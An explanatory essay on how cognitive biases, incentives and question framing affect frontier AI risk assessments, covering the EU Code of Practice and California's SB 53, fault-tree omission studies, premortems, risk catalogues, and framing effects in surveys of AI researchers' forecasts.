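# Behavioural economics and organisational psychology in AI risk assessment

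## What an AI risk assessment is and where human judgement enters it

An AI risk assessment is the process of identifying the harms an AI system could cause, estimating how likely and severe they are, and judging whether the risk is acceptable. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, carry one out before releasing a model and sometimes during training. The harms they look for include help with making a biological weapon, attacks on computer networks, and a model that evades its developer's control. Part of the work is measurement, but much of it is human judgement, and many of the people making those judgements work for the company whose product is under review. Research on cognitive bias, behavioural economics and organisational psychology deals with how such judgements go wrong.

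Assessors in older safety fields also rely on opinion, but they have more to check it against. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, traces quantified risk assessment to the nuclear and aerospace industries. Its main example is the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, whose analysts broke a reactor accident down into smaller failures, gave each failure a probability, and combined the probabilities into an estimate for the whole accident. This method requires someone to name in advance the ways a system might fail. Jackson and colleagues argue that nobody can do that well for general-purpose AI, because people use these models in open-ended settings and the reasoning behind a model's output is opaque. Assessors therefore rely on human judgement where the method falls short.

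### From a list of hazards to a decision

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, divides risk assessment into four steps. The developer identifies the risks, analyses each one, decides whether the risks are acceptable and, if not, adds safeguards and starts again. To see what people have to decide along the way, suppose a company is about to release a model that writes software well, and its staff wonder whether criminals could use it to break into hospital networks.

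Staff begin by listing hazards. Under the Code, they compile candidates from an appendix of risk types and from what they know of past incidents. They must also include four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They then write scenarios for each risk, in whatever number and detail they find appropriate. Offensive cyber operations are therefore already on the company's list, but staff still have to think of hospitals as a target and decide whether an attack through a hospital's software supplier deserves its own scenario. They are judging relevance, and mistakes matter because nobody estimates the probability of a hazard that was never listed.

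The company then estimates the risk. It runs evaluations, which are tests of what the model can do, and it may also consult incident databases, forecasts and panels of experts. Suppose the model completes six of ten practice break-ins. To get from that measurement to the chance that a hospital loses its patient records, someone must judge how closely the practice networks resemble real ones, how many criminals would try, how often the hospital's defenders would notice, and how bad the damage would be if they did not.

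Staff then have to combine these judgements. If three things must all happen for the harm to occur, and assessors put them at 50%, 20% and 10%, each assuming the previous one has happened, the estimated probability of harm is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1%. Errors multiply too, so if each estimate is twice too high, the result is eight times too high. Staff must also decide which figure to use when five experts give five different ones for the same step. They then choose how to express the result, since the Code allows a word such as "moderate", a grid of likelihood against impact, or a range of percentages and euros.

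To make the decision, the company compares the estimate with a criterion it wrote beforehand. For most risks, the criterion is a set of capability tiers, and the model must still be below at least one of them. The company also adds a safety margin to allow for factors such as tests that failed to bring out all the model can do and the past accuracy of similar assessments. To set the width of the margin, the company has to judge how fallible it is. It must also decide how much risk to accept in return for a useful product, which is a value judgement that testing cannot settle.

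Review is the last step, and it is repeated. Once a model is on the market, a signatory of the Code re-examines its framework (the document that describes how it manages risk) at least every twelve months, and sooner if a serious incident or near miss gives it reason to. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, because of luck or late correction. Someone has to judge whether a given event was a near miss, and whether a year without any is a sign of safety or luck.

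### Who requires an assessment, and how little they fix about it

In May 2024 sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to assess the risks of their models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. They also promised to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company may define its thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or other factors.

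Two legal regimes have followed. In the EU, the AI Act places duties on providers of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to be in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Signing the Code is one way to meet the duties. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluation organisation METR, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed, while Meta has declined and must show by other adequate means that it complies. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

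California's *SB 53* (2025) took effect at the start of 2026. Its strictest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish a framework, review it every year, and publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of the risk from using their models internally. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. It sets numerical thresholds for the harm but not for "foreseeable" or "material", so the assessor must decide how probable the harm has to be to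 count. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to Kodama and Chen. A similar law in New York takes effect in 2027.

All three leave the method largely open. The Code requires providers to use "state of the art" techniques to model and estimate risk, but Jackson and colleagues find that the Code doesn't define the term and that specialists don't agree on what it would mean. In California, developers define the thresholds against which they assess their own models. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that the California approach deliberately leaves the design of risk management to developers while giving public bodies the means to check their claims. It gives two reasons: the companies hold much of the relevant expertise, and early rules might entrench bad practice. Anthropic endorsed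 the law and welcomed its flexibility.

The argument is reasonable while methods are this immature, but one company may report "moderate" where another reports 2%, and an outsider cannot tell whether they disagree. The people given this latitude also work for companies with a stake in the answer. California may yet narrow that latitude. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the state published recommendations for further legislation that include safety and security standards and ongoing oversight of developers.

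### Three fields and the questions they ask

The modern study of how people misjudge probabilities owes most to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Their 1974 article on judgement under uncertainty described several mental shortcuts, or heuristics, that work well much of the time but mislead people in predictable ways. People using the availability heuristic judge how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind. Those using representativeness judge by resemblance to a typical case, and those who anchor start from a number already in view and adjust too little. In the hospital example, this research applies mostly to the listing and the estimating.

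Behavioural economists study how people choose when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to gain or lose by the choice. Their work matters most once a risk has been estimated and someone must decide whether to delay a release, how large a safety margin to keep, or what to do when a rival has already launched. A person can have a good estimate of a risk and still choose badly. Wanting to make a particular choice can also bias the estimate.

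Organisational psychologists study how groups and institutions notice or miss danger. An engineer at the software company may have seen the model do something alarming in a test. Whether the person who signs off the release hears about it depends on who reports to whom, what happened to the last employee who raised a concern, and how close the launch date is. The Code addresses part of this by committing its signatories to promote a healthy "risk culture", which is close to what researchers in other industries call safety culture. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets this commitment alongside the allocation of responsibilities for risk.

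### Bias, noise and motivational bias

Judgements can go wrong in different ways. Cognitive bias is a systematic error that pushes different people's answers in the same direction. Noise is variation between judgements that ought to agree. Motivational bias is distortion caused by the judge's interests or by social pressure, whether or not the judge notices it.

Suppose the true chance of a serious hospital attack in the year after release is 10%, and the company will hold the model back if its panel's average estimate is 8% or more. Three panels of five people might answer as follows.

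| Panel | Estimates (%) | Average (%) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 4 | Release |
| Noisy | 2, 5, 10, 15, 18 | 10 | Hold back |
| Noisy, with a stake in release | 2, 5, 8, 9, 9 | 6.6 | Release |

Statisticians often score estimates by the mean of the squared errors, which equals the square of the shared error plus the variance, a measure of scatter. This is 36 + 0.4 = 36.4 for the biased panel and 0 + 35.6 = 35.6 for the noisy panel, so the individuals on the two panels are about equally inaccurate. Averaging the estimates eliminates the noisy panel's error but leaves the biased panel's shared error unchanged, and adding more members with the same bias would not reduce it.

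The last panel has the same people as the noisy one, but they know the 8% rule and would like the product to be released. Those with low estimates have no reason to change them. Those with high estimates have lowered them, perhaps sincerely. The panel's mean squared error falls to 19 because the two highest estimates are now closer to the truth, but its average has dropped below 8%, so the company releases a model that it would have held back under its own rule. The estimates also look more settled to an outside reader.

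In a real assessment, nobody knows the right answer. Assessors can still detect noise by asking several people the same question and comparing their answers. They can detect bias directly only if the right answer eventually becomes known, which for unprecedented catastrophes may never happen in time to be useful. They can look for motivational bias indirectly by comparing people who have a stake with people who have none, although the two groups will usually also differ in what they know.

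### How the study of bias reached AI risk

An early contribution from the first of the three fields came in 2008, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, published a chapter on the cognitive biases that might affect people's judgement of global risks. He discussed more than a dozen, applying laboratory findings to disasters too large to reproduce in a laboratory. One example is availability bias. People who judge risks by what they can remember will tend to underestimate the risk of human extinction, because nobody can remember one. Applying the findings in this way is an argument by analogy. It may well be right, but the experiments tested students and other volunteers on much smaller matters.

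Davies and Roy-Stang extended the list and applied it to AI in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (*AI and Ethics*, 2025). Researchers have named over 200 behavioural biases, often with several names for the same one, and have no agreed way of classifying them. Davies and Roy-Stang therefore drew on existing lists from work on project and change management, a website's catalogue and Yudkowsky's chapter, and chose the biases they thought most relevant to AI. They then dropped any that had less convincing evidence or for which they could find no meaningful AI example. This is a sensible way to begin a field, but it does not establish which biases do the most damage, and it would have excluded a damaging bias that was hard to illustrate.

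Davies and Roy-Stang predict that anchoring may affect AI forecasts. If a respected researcher says publicly that machines will take over all jobs in five to seven years, other researchers who hear this may give estimates closer to that figure than they otherwise would. A date in a question can have the same effect. In their hypothetical example, an interviewer first asks someone whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that exceeds the average person across nearly all fields, will arrive before 2050. The interviewer then asks for a year, and the person says 2081, but might have said 2200 if the interviewer had not mentioned 2050. Davies and Roy-Stang suggest an experiment to test whether real forecasts, including those of experts, show this effect.

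Davies and Roy-Stang also predict that if there are many routes to losing control over AI and each looks improbable, people will underestimate the total risk. In a classic experiment, participants could bet on drawing a red marble seven times running from a bag that was 90% red, or on drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red. They consistently preferred the first bet, although its chance of winning is 0.9^7, about 48%, and the second's is 1 − 0.9^7, about 52%. People seem to overestimate the chance that all of several likely events will happen, and to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely events will. Ten independent routes to loss of control at 2% each would make a total of about 18%, but routes that share a cause overlap, so the true total could be far smaller. The marble bets also differed by only four percentage points, so the experiment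 shows the direction of the error but gives little evidence of its size in a case like this.

These biases can make AI seem either more or less dangerous than it is. Someone who has just watched a film about killer robots, or read a month of alarming headlines, may overestimate the danger, while someone who has heard a company repeat that its products are thoroughly tested may underestimate it. A chance run of mishaps can look like a trend towards disaster, and a run of successes like proof of safety. The literature on bias is therefore not a case for more or less worry about AI. Someone correcting an assessor's estimate for availability bias needs to know what the assessor has seen or heard to tell whether the estimate is likely to be too high or too low.

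The paper's main limitation is that it mostly proposes tests without running them. For instance, Davies and Roy-Stang suggest asking people to compare the chance that Meta will create AGI this century with the chance that anyone will. The second cannot be lower than the first, but 85% of participants in the best-known experiment of this type made the equivalent mistake, as did 58% in a later replication. The paper does not test whether AI risk assessors would make this mistake when judging their own models.

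Researchers have applied these fields to AI in four kinds of study. In reviews by analogy, such as the two just described, they consider how findings from elsewhere might apply to AI. In survey experiments, they give randomly chosen groups different wordings of the same question about AI, so any difference in the answers beyond chance must come from the wording. Structured elicitations use a fixed procedure to collect and combine probability estimates from selected experts, which shows how much the experts disagree and sometimes why. Case studies trace what happened inside a company or agency, usually from documents and interviews. They come closest to the conditions in which people assess AI risk in practice, but they offer the least control over other influences.

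## How hazards get left off the list

People start a list of hazards largely from memory, so they tend to favour harms that resemble something they have seen or read about. Much of this is explained by the availability heuristic, the habit of judging likelihood by how easily examples come to mind. It usually works because common events are easier to recall than rare ones, but it misleads people when an event is memorable for some other reason.

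*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a study in which students and members of an American civic organisation estimated the annual number of deaths from 41 causes. Participants usually knew which causes were the most and least common. But they judged homicide to be about as common as death from stroke, although stroke killed roughly 11 times as many people. The causes they overestimated were mostly dramatic, while those they underestimated tended to kill one person at a time and attract little attention. Coverage in two newspapers had a similar slant, although it may have reflected readers' concerns as well as shaping them.

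People can't recall an example of a harm that has never happened. Slovic and colleagues cite a 1962 study in which people living on flood plains seemed to treat recent floods as an upper limit on the losses worth planning for. Davies and Roy-Stang predict something similar in AI teams. If a product has obvious harms to fix before launch, developers may set their safety goals around those harms and fail to look for others.

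Vivid description can draw attention to hazards that nobody has experienced. In the 1970s, gene-splicing researchers drew public attention to some hypothetical dangers of their work. Slovic and colleagues report that the researchers soon regretted this because frightening scenarios dominated the debate. A list is therefore most likely to omit harms that nobody has experienced or described vividly.

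### The car that would not start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people notice gaps in a list of causes. A fault tree is a diagram that starts from a failure and branches into the things that could produce it. The full tree for a car that fails to start had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Some participants saw the full tree, and others saw one with three of the named branches removed. All participants were told that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility. They then divided 100 delayed trips among the branches they saw.

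Anyone who noticed that causes were missing should have counted them under "other". The right-hand column below shows how large "other" would then have been, based on the answers of people who saw the full tree.

| Participants | Branches removed | Number of people | Given to "other" | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | None | 93 | 7.8% | |
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
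| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | None | 13 | 6.0% | |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Students who saw the full tree attributed 39 of the 100 delays to starting-system faults, ignition faults and mischief. When those branches were missing, the "other" category rose by only about 6. Most of the rest went to the causes still listed, and the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged the car less likely to fail to start. This matters most for an AI risk assessment because it suggests that a short list can lower the estimate of total risk.

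The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. However, the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "other", compared with 16% for the students who saw the same shortened tree. There were too few mechanics to draw a firm conclusion from this difference, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later paper on the same effect, also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully.

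Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, examined three possible reasons for the effect. People may fail to think of the missing causes, they may be unsure which heading a cause belongs under, or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. Russo and Kolzow treat the first reason, availability, as the broadest threat. If students overlook a cause as familiar as a flat battery when it is not on the page, AI assessors could easily overlook a hazard that nobody has met, although the assessors have more time and can consult colleagues.

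Telling people to be careful is unlikely to be enough. In *Judged frequency of lethal events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) told participants to avoid these sources of bias, but the participants could not correct for them. Changing how people produce the list is a more promising remedy.

### Starting from a catalogue

One remedy is to begin with hazards that others have already named. In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,725 risks from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks and classified them by cause and by domain. The causal classification records whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. The domain classification has seven categories, such as misinformation. The project's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial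 Intelligence?*, divides these seven into 24 subdomains.

For each subdomain, an assessment team could write either a scenario or a reason for leaving it out. As a second check, the team could compare its list with the eight combinations of the causal classification's three distinctions. In the hospital example, staff will readily think of criminals deliberately misusing the model after release. They may not think of the model accidentally reaching a real hospital's network during an internal test, which is the combination of AI system, unintentional and before deployment.

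The evidence for this remedy comes from comparing documents. When the repository launched in 2024, MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, CSAIL, reported that even the most thorough single framework missed about 30% of the risks found across all of them. A team that copies one framework will therefore probably miss hazards that a broader catalogue includes. But the comparison measures only coverage of risks that other documents mention, not whether teams that use the catalogue find more of the hazards that later cause harm. A hazard's inclusion in the catalogue also doesn't indicate its severity, which experts have rated separately for the 24 subdomains.

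Even a broad catalogue contains only the hazards that someone has recorded. The MIT AI Risk Repository began with just over 700 risks and 23 subdomains. Burges Salmon's *MIT living AI Risk Repository*, a law firm's summary of a later update, reports a new subdomain for multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with one another. A team using the first edition would have had no heading to remind it to consider these risks. The repository's own *Repository Update* (2025) then added nine more frameworks. A team therefore needs the current edition and a way to find hazards that are not in it.

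The choice of headings can also affect how important a hazard looks. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people gave a branch of the car tree more weight when it appeared as two separate branches. A domain with many subdomains may likewise look more dangerous than one with few, even if the only difference is how finely they are divided.

### Premortems and separate lists

In a premortem, a team assumes that its plan has already failed and explains why. The leader might announce that it is a year after release and the launch has been a disaster. The description of the failure should be vague at this stage. If the leader says that criminals have stolen a hospital's records, the team will look for ways to cause a harm that is already on its list. Each person spends a few minutes alone writing down possible reasons for the failure, then everyone reads theirs out in turn and the team revises the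 plan.

The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in a 2007 *Harvard Business Review* article. He wrote that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to correctly identify the reasons for it by 30%. The research behind this figure, which Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington published in 1989, does not support the word "correctly". They asked people to explain hypothetical events and examined the number and type of reasons given, but did not test whether those reasons would have predicted anything. People produced more reasons when told that the event was certain to happen or had happened, and this certainty mattered more than whether the event lay in the past or the future.

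In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked people to evaluate a plan for handling a flu epidemic. A premortem reduced their confidence in the plan more than other forms of criticism, such as listing its weaknesses. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people started out overconfident, and this study also did not compare predictions with events.

The evidence supports using premortems to produce more reasons, which is useful when making a list because a team can drop weak items later. It does not show that premortems improve forecasts, and they might make forecasts worse. Slovic and colleagues warn that merely discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem riskier, whatever the evidence. A team that has just spent an hour explaining a disaster will therefore probably be bad at estimating its probability.

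Research outside the premortem also supports having people write down ideas alone before they talk. In a 1958 experiment at Yale, Donald Taylor and colleagues compared groups of four who brainstormed together with sets of four who worked alone and whose ideas were then pooled. The people working alone produced nearly twice as many different ideas. Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe later traced much of this gap to group members having to wait while others spoke. These experiments counted ideas on creative problems, mostly from students, so they apply to AI hazards only by analogy. Still, separate lists take little effort, and they also prevent a senior colleague's first suggestion from steering everyone else.

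Davies and Roy-Stang recommend that AI developers require teams to document several potential risks before choosing which safety mechanisms to work on. They also suggest giving each board member the options in a different random order, because people remember the first and last items on a list best. They report no trial of either measure in an AI company.

### When a company knows the hazard and leaves it out

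These remedies help with hazards that nobody on the team has thought of. Companies also leave out some hazards they know well. In *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, Maynard (2026) compares safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026, and calls the neglected hazards "orphan risks". Anthropic's AI model Fable 5 wrote an earlier version of the paper under Maynard's direction, and Maynard then rewrote it without the model. Anthropic is one of the four companies compared, which is a reason to check the paper's judgements against the documents.

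The main example is persuasion, meaning the use of a model to change people's beliefs. In December 2023, OpenAI made persuasion one of four tracked categories in the first version of its safety framework, with a scale from low to critical. It removed the category in April 2025, when it limited the framework to severe harms, meaning those that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its usage policies and misuse investigations, but it no longer published thresholds for it. In May 2026, much of the same risk returned as "harmful manipulation" in a document that OpenAI wrote to meet new legal requirements in California and the EU.

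Availability is a poor explanation for the removal, because OpenAI's staff had already thought of the risk and gave a reason for dropping it. People also overestimate deaths from dramatic causes, and this related bias could have influenced the definition of severe harm, which favours sudden mass casualties over harm spread thinly across a population. But a company could also choose that definition to limit its framework to a few extreme dangers.

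Incentives are a more plausible explanation. Maynard identifies four filters that determine which risks stay in the frameworks companies write for themselves: whether the risk is measurable, whether it is severe enough, whether others can audit it, and how much managing it would put the company at a disadvantage to its competitors. A risk is more likely to delay a release if it is a tracked category than if it is handled through usage policies. However, OpenAI kept cyberattacks and biological weapons as tracked categories, and these can delay a release too. Persuasion is also harder to measure than either, so the measurability and competition filters both predict its omission. Published documents cannot show which mattered more to the people who made the decision.

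Legal duty best explains why the risk came back. Maynard finds little evidence that manipulation had suddenly become more likely in the intervening year, but the law had changed. The EU's Code probably mattered more than California's statute because it names harmful manipulation, while the statute defines catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and property damage. Legal duty does not explain the removal, which happened while the Code was still a draft and before California passed its law.

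The best reading of this case is that OpenAI's own definition of severe harm removed the category and the law restored it. Incentives may have influenced the definition, but the evidence is circumstantial. Maynard also attributes the exclusion to how the companies define risk, and proposes defining it as a threat to something people value, which would include harms that do not kill thousands. Most of the frameworks that the four companies chose for themselves omit manipulation, so the pattern extends beyond OpenAI, although the evidence for it comes largely from one type of risk. A company using OpenAI's 2025 definition could leave out harms well above the threshold in California's statute.

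### How to tell that a list is too short

A reviewer cannot see a missing hazard but can look at how the team made its list. It is a bad sign if every item resembles a past incident or matches a test the company already runs, if the team consulted a catalogue but kept no record of what it rejected and why, or if a category disappeared between versions without new evidence that the risk had fallen. A small allowance for "other" hazards is especially suspect if it rests on intuition, given the car example.

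Slovic and colleagues also list six kinds of pathway to disaster that experts in other industries have missed. If none of the hazards on an AI list falls under one of these headings, the reviewer should ask why. The right-hand column applies these headings to the hospital example.

| Often overlooked | Example from Slovic and colleagues | Possible hazard in the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant repeatedly misdiagnosed the reactor's problems | Staff disable a safeguard by mistake during an update |
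| Limits of current science | DDT came into wide use before scientists had considered its side effects | The model has a skill that no existing test measures |
| How a system works as a whole | Designers of the DC-10 airliner did not realise that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital controls | The model cannot complete an attack alone but can with other software tools |
| Slow, cumulative effects | Scientists were slow to discover the effects of acid rain | Hospital software gathers more flaws each year as programmers rely on the model |
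| People's response to safety measures | Dams and levees encouraged building on flood plains | Hospitals relax their own checks because they trust the developer's safeguards |
| One cause behind several failures | A single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant | One trick for evading safeguards defeats every filter at once |

If two people have made separate lists, the reviewer can also estimate how many hazards both have missed. Suppose one assessor lists 12 hazards and another lists 10, and 4 appear on both lists. The second assessor found a third of the first one's hazards. If she also found a third of all hazards, the total is about 30 (12 × 10 ÷ 4). The two have named 18 between them, so roughly 12 are missing. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from repeated captures. The calculation assumes that every hazard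 is equally easy to think of, which availability makes unlikely. Obvious hazards will tend to appear on both lists, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. A large estimated gap is therefore a good reason to keep looking, but a small one is only weak evidence that the lists are nearly complete.

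## How the wording of a question changes the probability

After listing a hazard, assessors have to ask people how likely it is, and the answer depends partly on how they ask. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by the wording or format of a logically identical question. Several teams have tested for framing effects in survey experiments on AI researchers, so the evidence for these effects relies less on analogy than the evidence for most other biases.

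### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts, a research group, has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first round, which 352 researchers answered in 2016. Most of them estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A random subset instead estimated when machines would be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

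The two dates were 77 years apart, although they should be close together because an occupation consists largely of tasks. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap in 2023, when 1,714 researchers answered the question about tasks and 774 answered the one about occupations. According to a Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the gap appeared again in the latest round, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

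| Survey | Year with a 50% chance, every task | Year with a 50% chance, every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Even the newest of these answers is almost two years old, and AI has changed a great deal since, so the dates are mostly of historical interest. The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations has lasted through four surveys, though it has shrunk in years and grown as a ratio. In 2016 researchers put the automation of every occupation 2.7 times as far away as the automation of every task. In 2024 they put it about four times as far away (74 years against 18).

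Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, and the two versions differed in more than one word. Only the version about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. In the version about occupations, respondents first considered four specific jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then named a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a job that is hard to automate may have led them to give a later date for all occupations. Some may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Others may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although they were told to consider only feasibility.

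Random assignment therefore shows that something in the package changed the answers, but not which part. AI Impacts could find out by asking about occupations with and without the four jobs. In the hospital example, one assessor might ask whether the model can carry out every step of an attack, and another whether it can replace a criminal gang's hacker. If their experts give different probabilities, the assessors could easily conclude that the experts disagree about the model.

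### Fixed years or fixed probabilities

The second comparison is cleaner because both questions ask for points on the same curve, which shows how likely someone thinks it is that an event will have happened by each future year. A fixed-years question gives dates and asks for probabilities, such as how likely the event is within 10, 20 and 50 years. A fixed-probabilities question gives probabilities and asks for dates, such as how many years it will take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. A consistent person's answers to one should therefore fit their answers to the other.

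In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent one of two question formats for the whole survey. The fixed-probabilities format asked how many years it would take for an event to reach given probabilities, and the fixed-years format asked how likely the event was within given numbers of years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves for each format. The average chance that machines could do every task reached 50% after 17 years with fixed probabilities and after 34 years with fixed years. The format therefore changed whether the average forecast made this more likely than not within 20 years.

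*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) found an effect of about the same size in a separate survey from 2019. Among 289 researchers, asking for the year by which a given probability would be reached produced timelines 57% shorter than asking for the probability by a given year. A difference of that size would reduce a forecast of 40 years to about 17. In an analysis of demographic characteristics alone, researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia gave timelines 49% shorter than those who had taken it in North America. When the analysis also included features of the survey, the question format was the only statistically significant predictor.

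People may start from a low number in both formats and adjust upwards too little, though these surveys did not test this explanation. Respondents asked for a probability would then give one that is too low, implying a later date for the event, while those asked for a number of years would give too few, implying an earlier one.

It is not clear which format is more accurate. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in 2017 and averaged the two, as they did again in 2023. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) give some support to fixed probabilities in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*. They asked 1,147 people recruited online to forecast quantities such as the exchange rate between the dollar and the rouble. The correlation between people's accuracy in the first forecasting survey and their accuracy in the last was 0.58 with fixed probabilities and 0.26 when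 they assigned probabilities to fixed ranges of values. Fixed probabilities were therefore better at separating good forecasters from bad ones, but this does not show that they produce better forecasts. Some people also found fixed probabilities confusing and gave numbers that went down where they had to go up.

In 2023, the format of the question changed the forecast by 17 years. That is more than the 13 years by which the combined forecast shortened between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the largest change between any two rounds. The shortening was probably real, because even the longer of the two 2023 forecasts, 34 years, was below the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. A company that asks its experts the same question in the same words every year can learn whether they are becoming more worried, but it learns much less about how worried they should be.

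Answers can also stay almost the same when the question changes. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked new respondents about an easier milestone, when machines would outperform the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. Using the same analysis for both surveys, they got a forecast of 2060, compared with 2058 for the stricter "every task" milestone in 2016. Researchers may have come to expect slower progress during those three years, which would have offset the easier milestone. Or they may have been estimating a date for human-level AI in general and paying little attention to the definition.

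### One in 20 or one in 15 million

These surveys are mostly about dates. An AI risk assessment more often needs the probability of a rare catastrophe, and the format of the question can affect that estimate far more.

The best-known example comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran a tournament on threats to humanity in 2022. According to a post Bridget Williams wrote with the Institute, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions) took part. Alongside the tournament, the Institute surveyed 912 college graduates, mostly from the UK and the US. The graduates' median estimate was 5% for the chance of human extinction by 2100 and 2% for the chance of extinction caused by AI by then.

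The Institute then asked the same group the question in a different form. Ezra Karger, its research director, describes the result in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Respondents first saw a list of ten events with their probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in "1 in X". The median estimate was now 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. These estimates had fallen by factors of 750,000 and 600,000 respectively.

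The Institute changed the scale and added the examples at the same time, and respondents answered the percentage question first, so it is unclear how much each change contributed. A follow-up suggests that the examples had at least some effect. When the Institute removed the least likely events from the list, several people chose the lowest remaining probability. Karger suggests that these people may be very bad at judging small probabilities, or may only be trying to say that the risk is very low. In the second case, the number is not really an estimate.

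Estimates of tiny probabilities depend so much on the scale because the two scales space them differently. On a line from 0% to 100%, 5% and 1 in 15 million are less than a twentieth of the line apart, so someone who thinks in percentages may see little difference between them. On a scale where each step is ten times less likely than the last, they are almost six steps apart. The difference matters when someone multiplies the probability by the size of the harm. For an event that would cost €1 billion, a 5% chance gives an expected loss of €50 million, and a 1 in 15 million chance gives about €67.

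Each format probably distorts answers in its own way. People rarely use percentages for anything below 1%, so many who believe the chance is one in a million will write 1% or 2% instead of 0.0001%. Karger mentions an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI causing human extinction and put the chance at about 15%. The "1 in X" format resembles lottery odds, and people may choose a huge X to express disbelief. They may also rely too heavily on the examples, such as deaths from lightning. Statisticians can count those deaths but have no such count for human extinction, so the lightning figure is little help in estimating the risk of extinction.

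The estimated risk of extinction caused by AI, relative to extinction from any cause, stayed fairly stable when the format changed. The median for the former was 40% of the median for the latter in the first survey and 50% in the second. These are ratios between medians, so they are only a rough guide, but they suggest that people can compare two risks more consistently than they can estimate either one.

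The wording may affect experts too. In the tournament, the experts gave a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 and the superforecasters gave 1%, with both groups answering in percentages. Karger said in 2024 that the Institute had not yet tried the other format on either group. One of the Institute's employees expected a smaller effect in both groups, because the experts mostly had settled views and the superforecasters were used to probabilities. This is plausible, but an effect a thousand times smaller would still change an estimate by a factor of 750.

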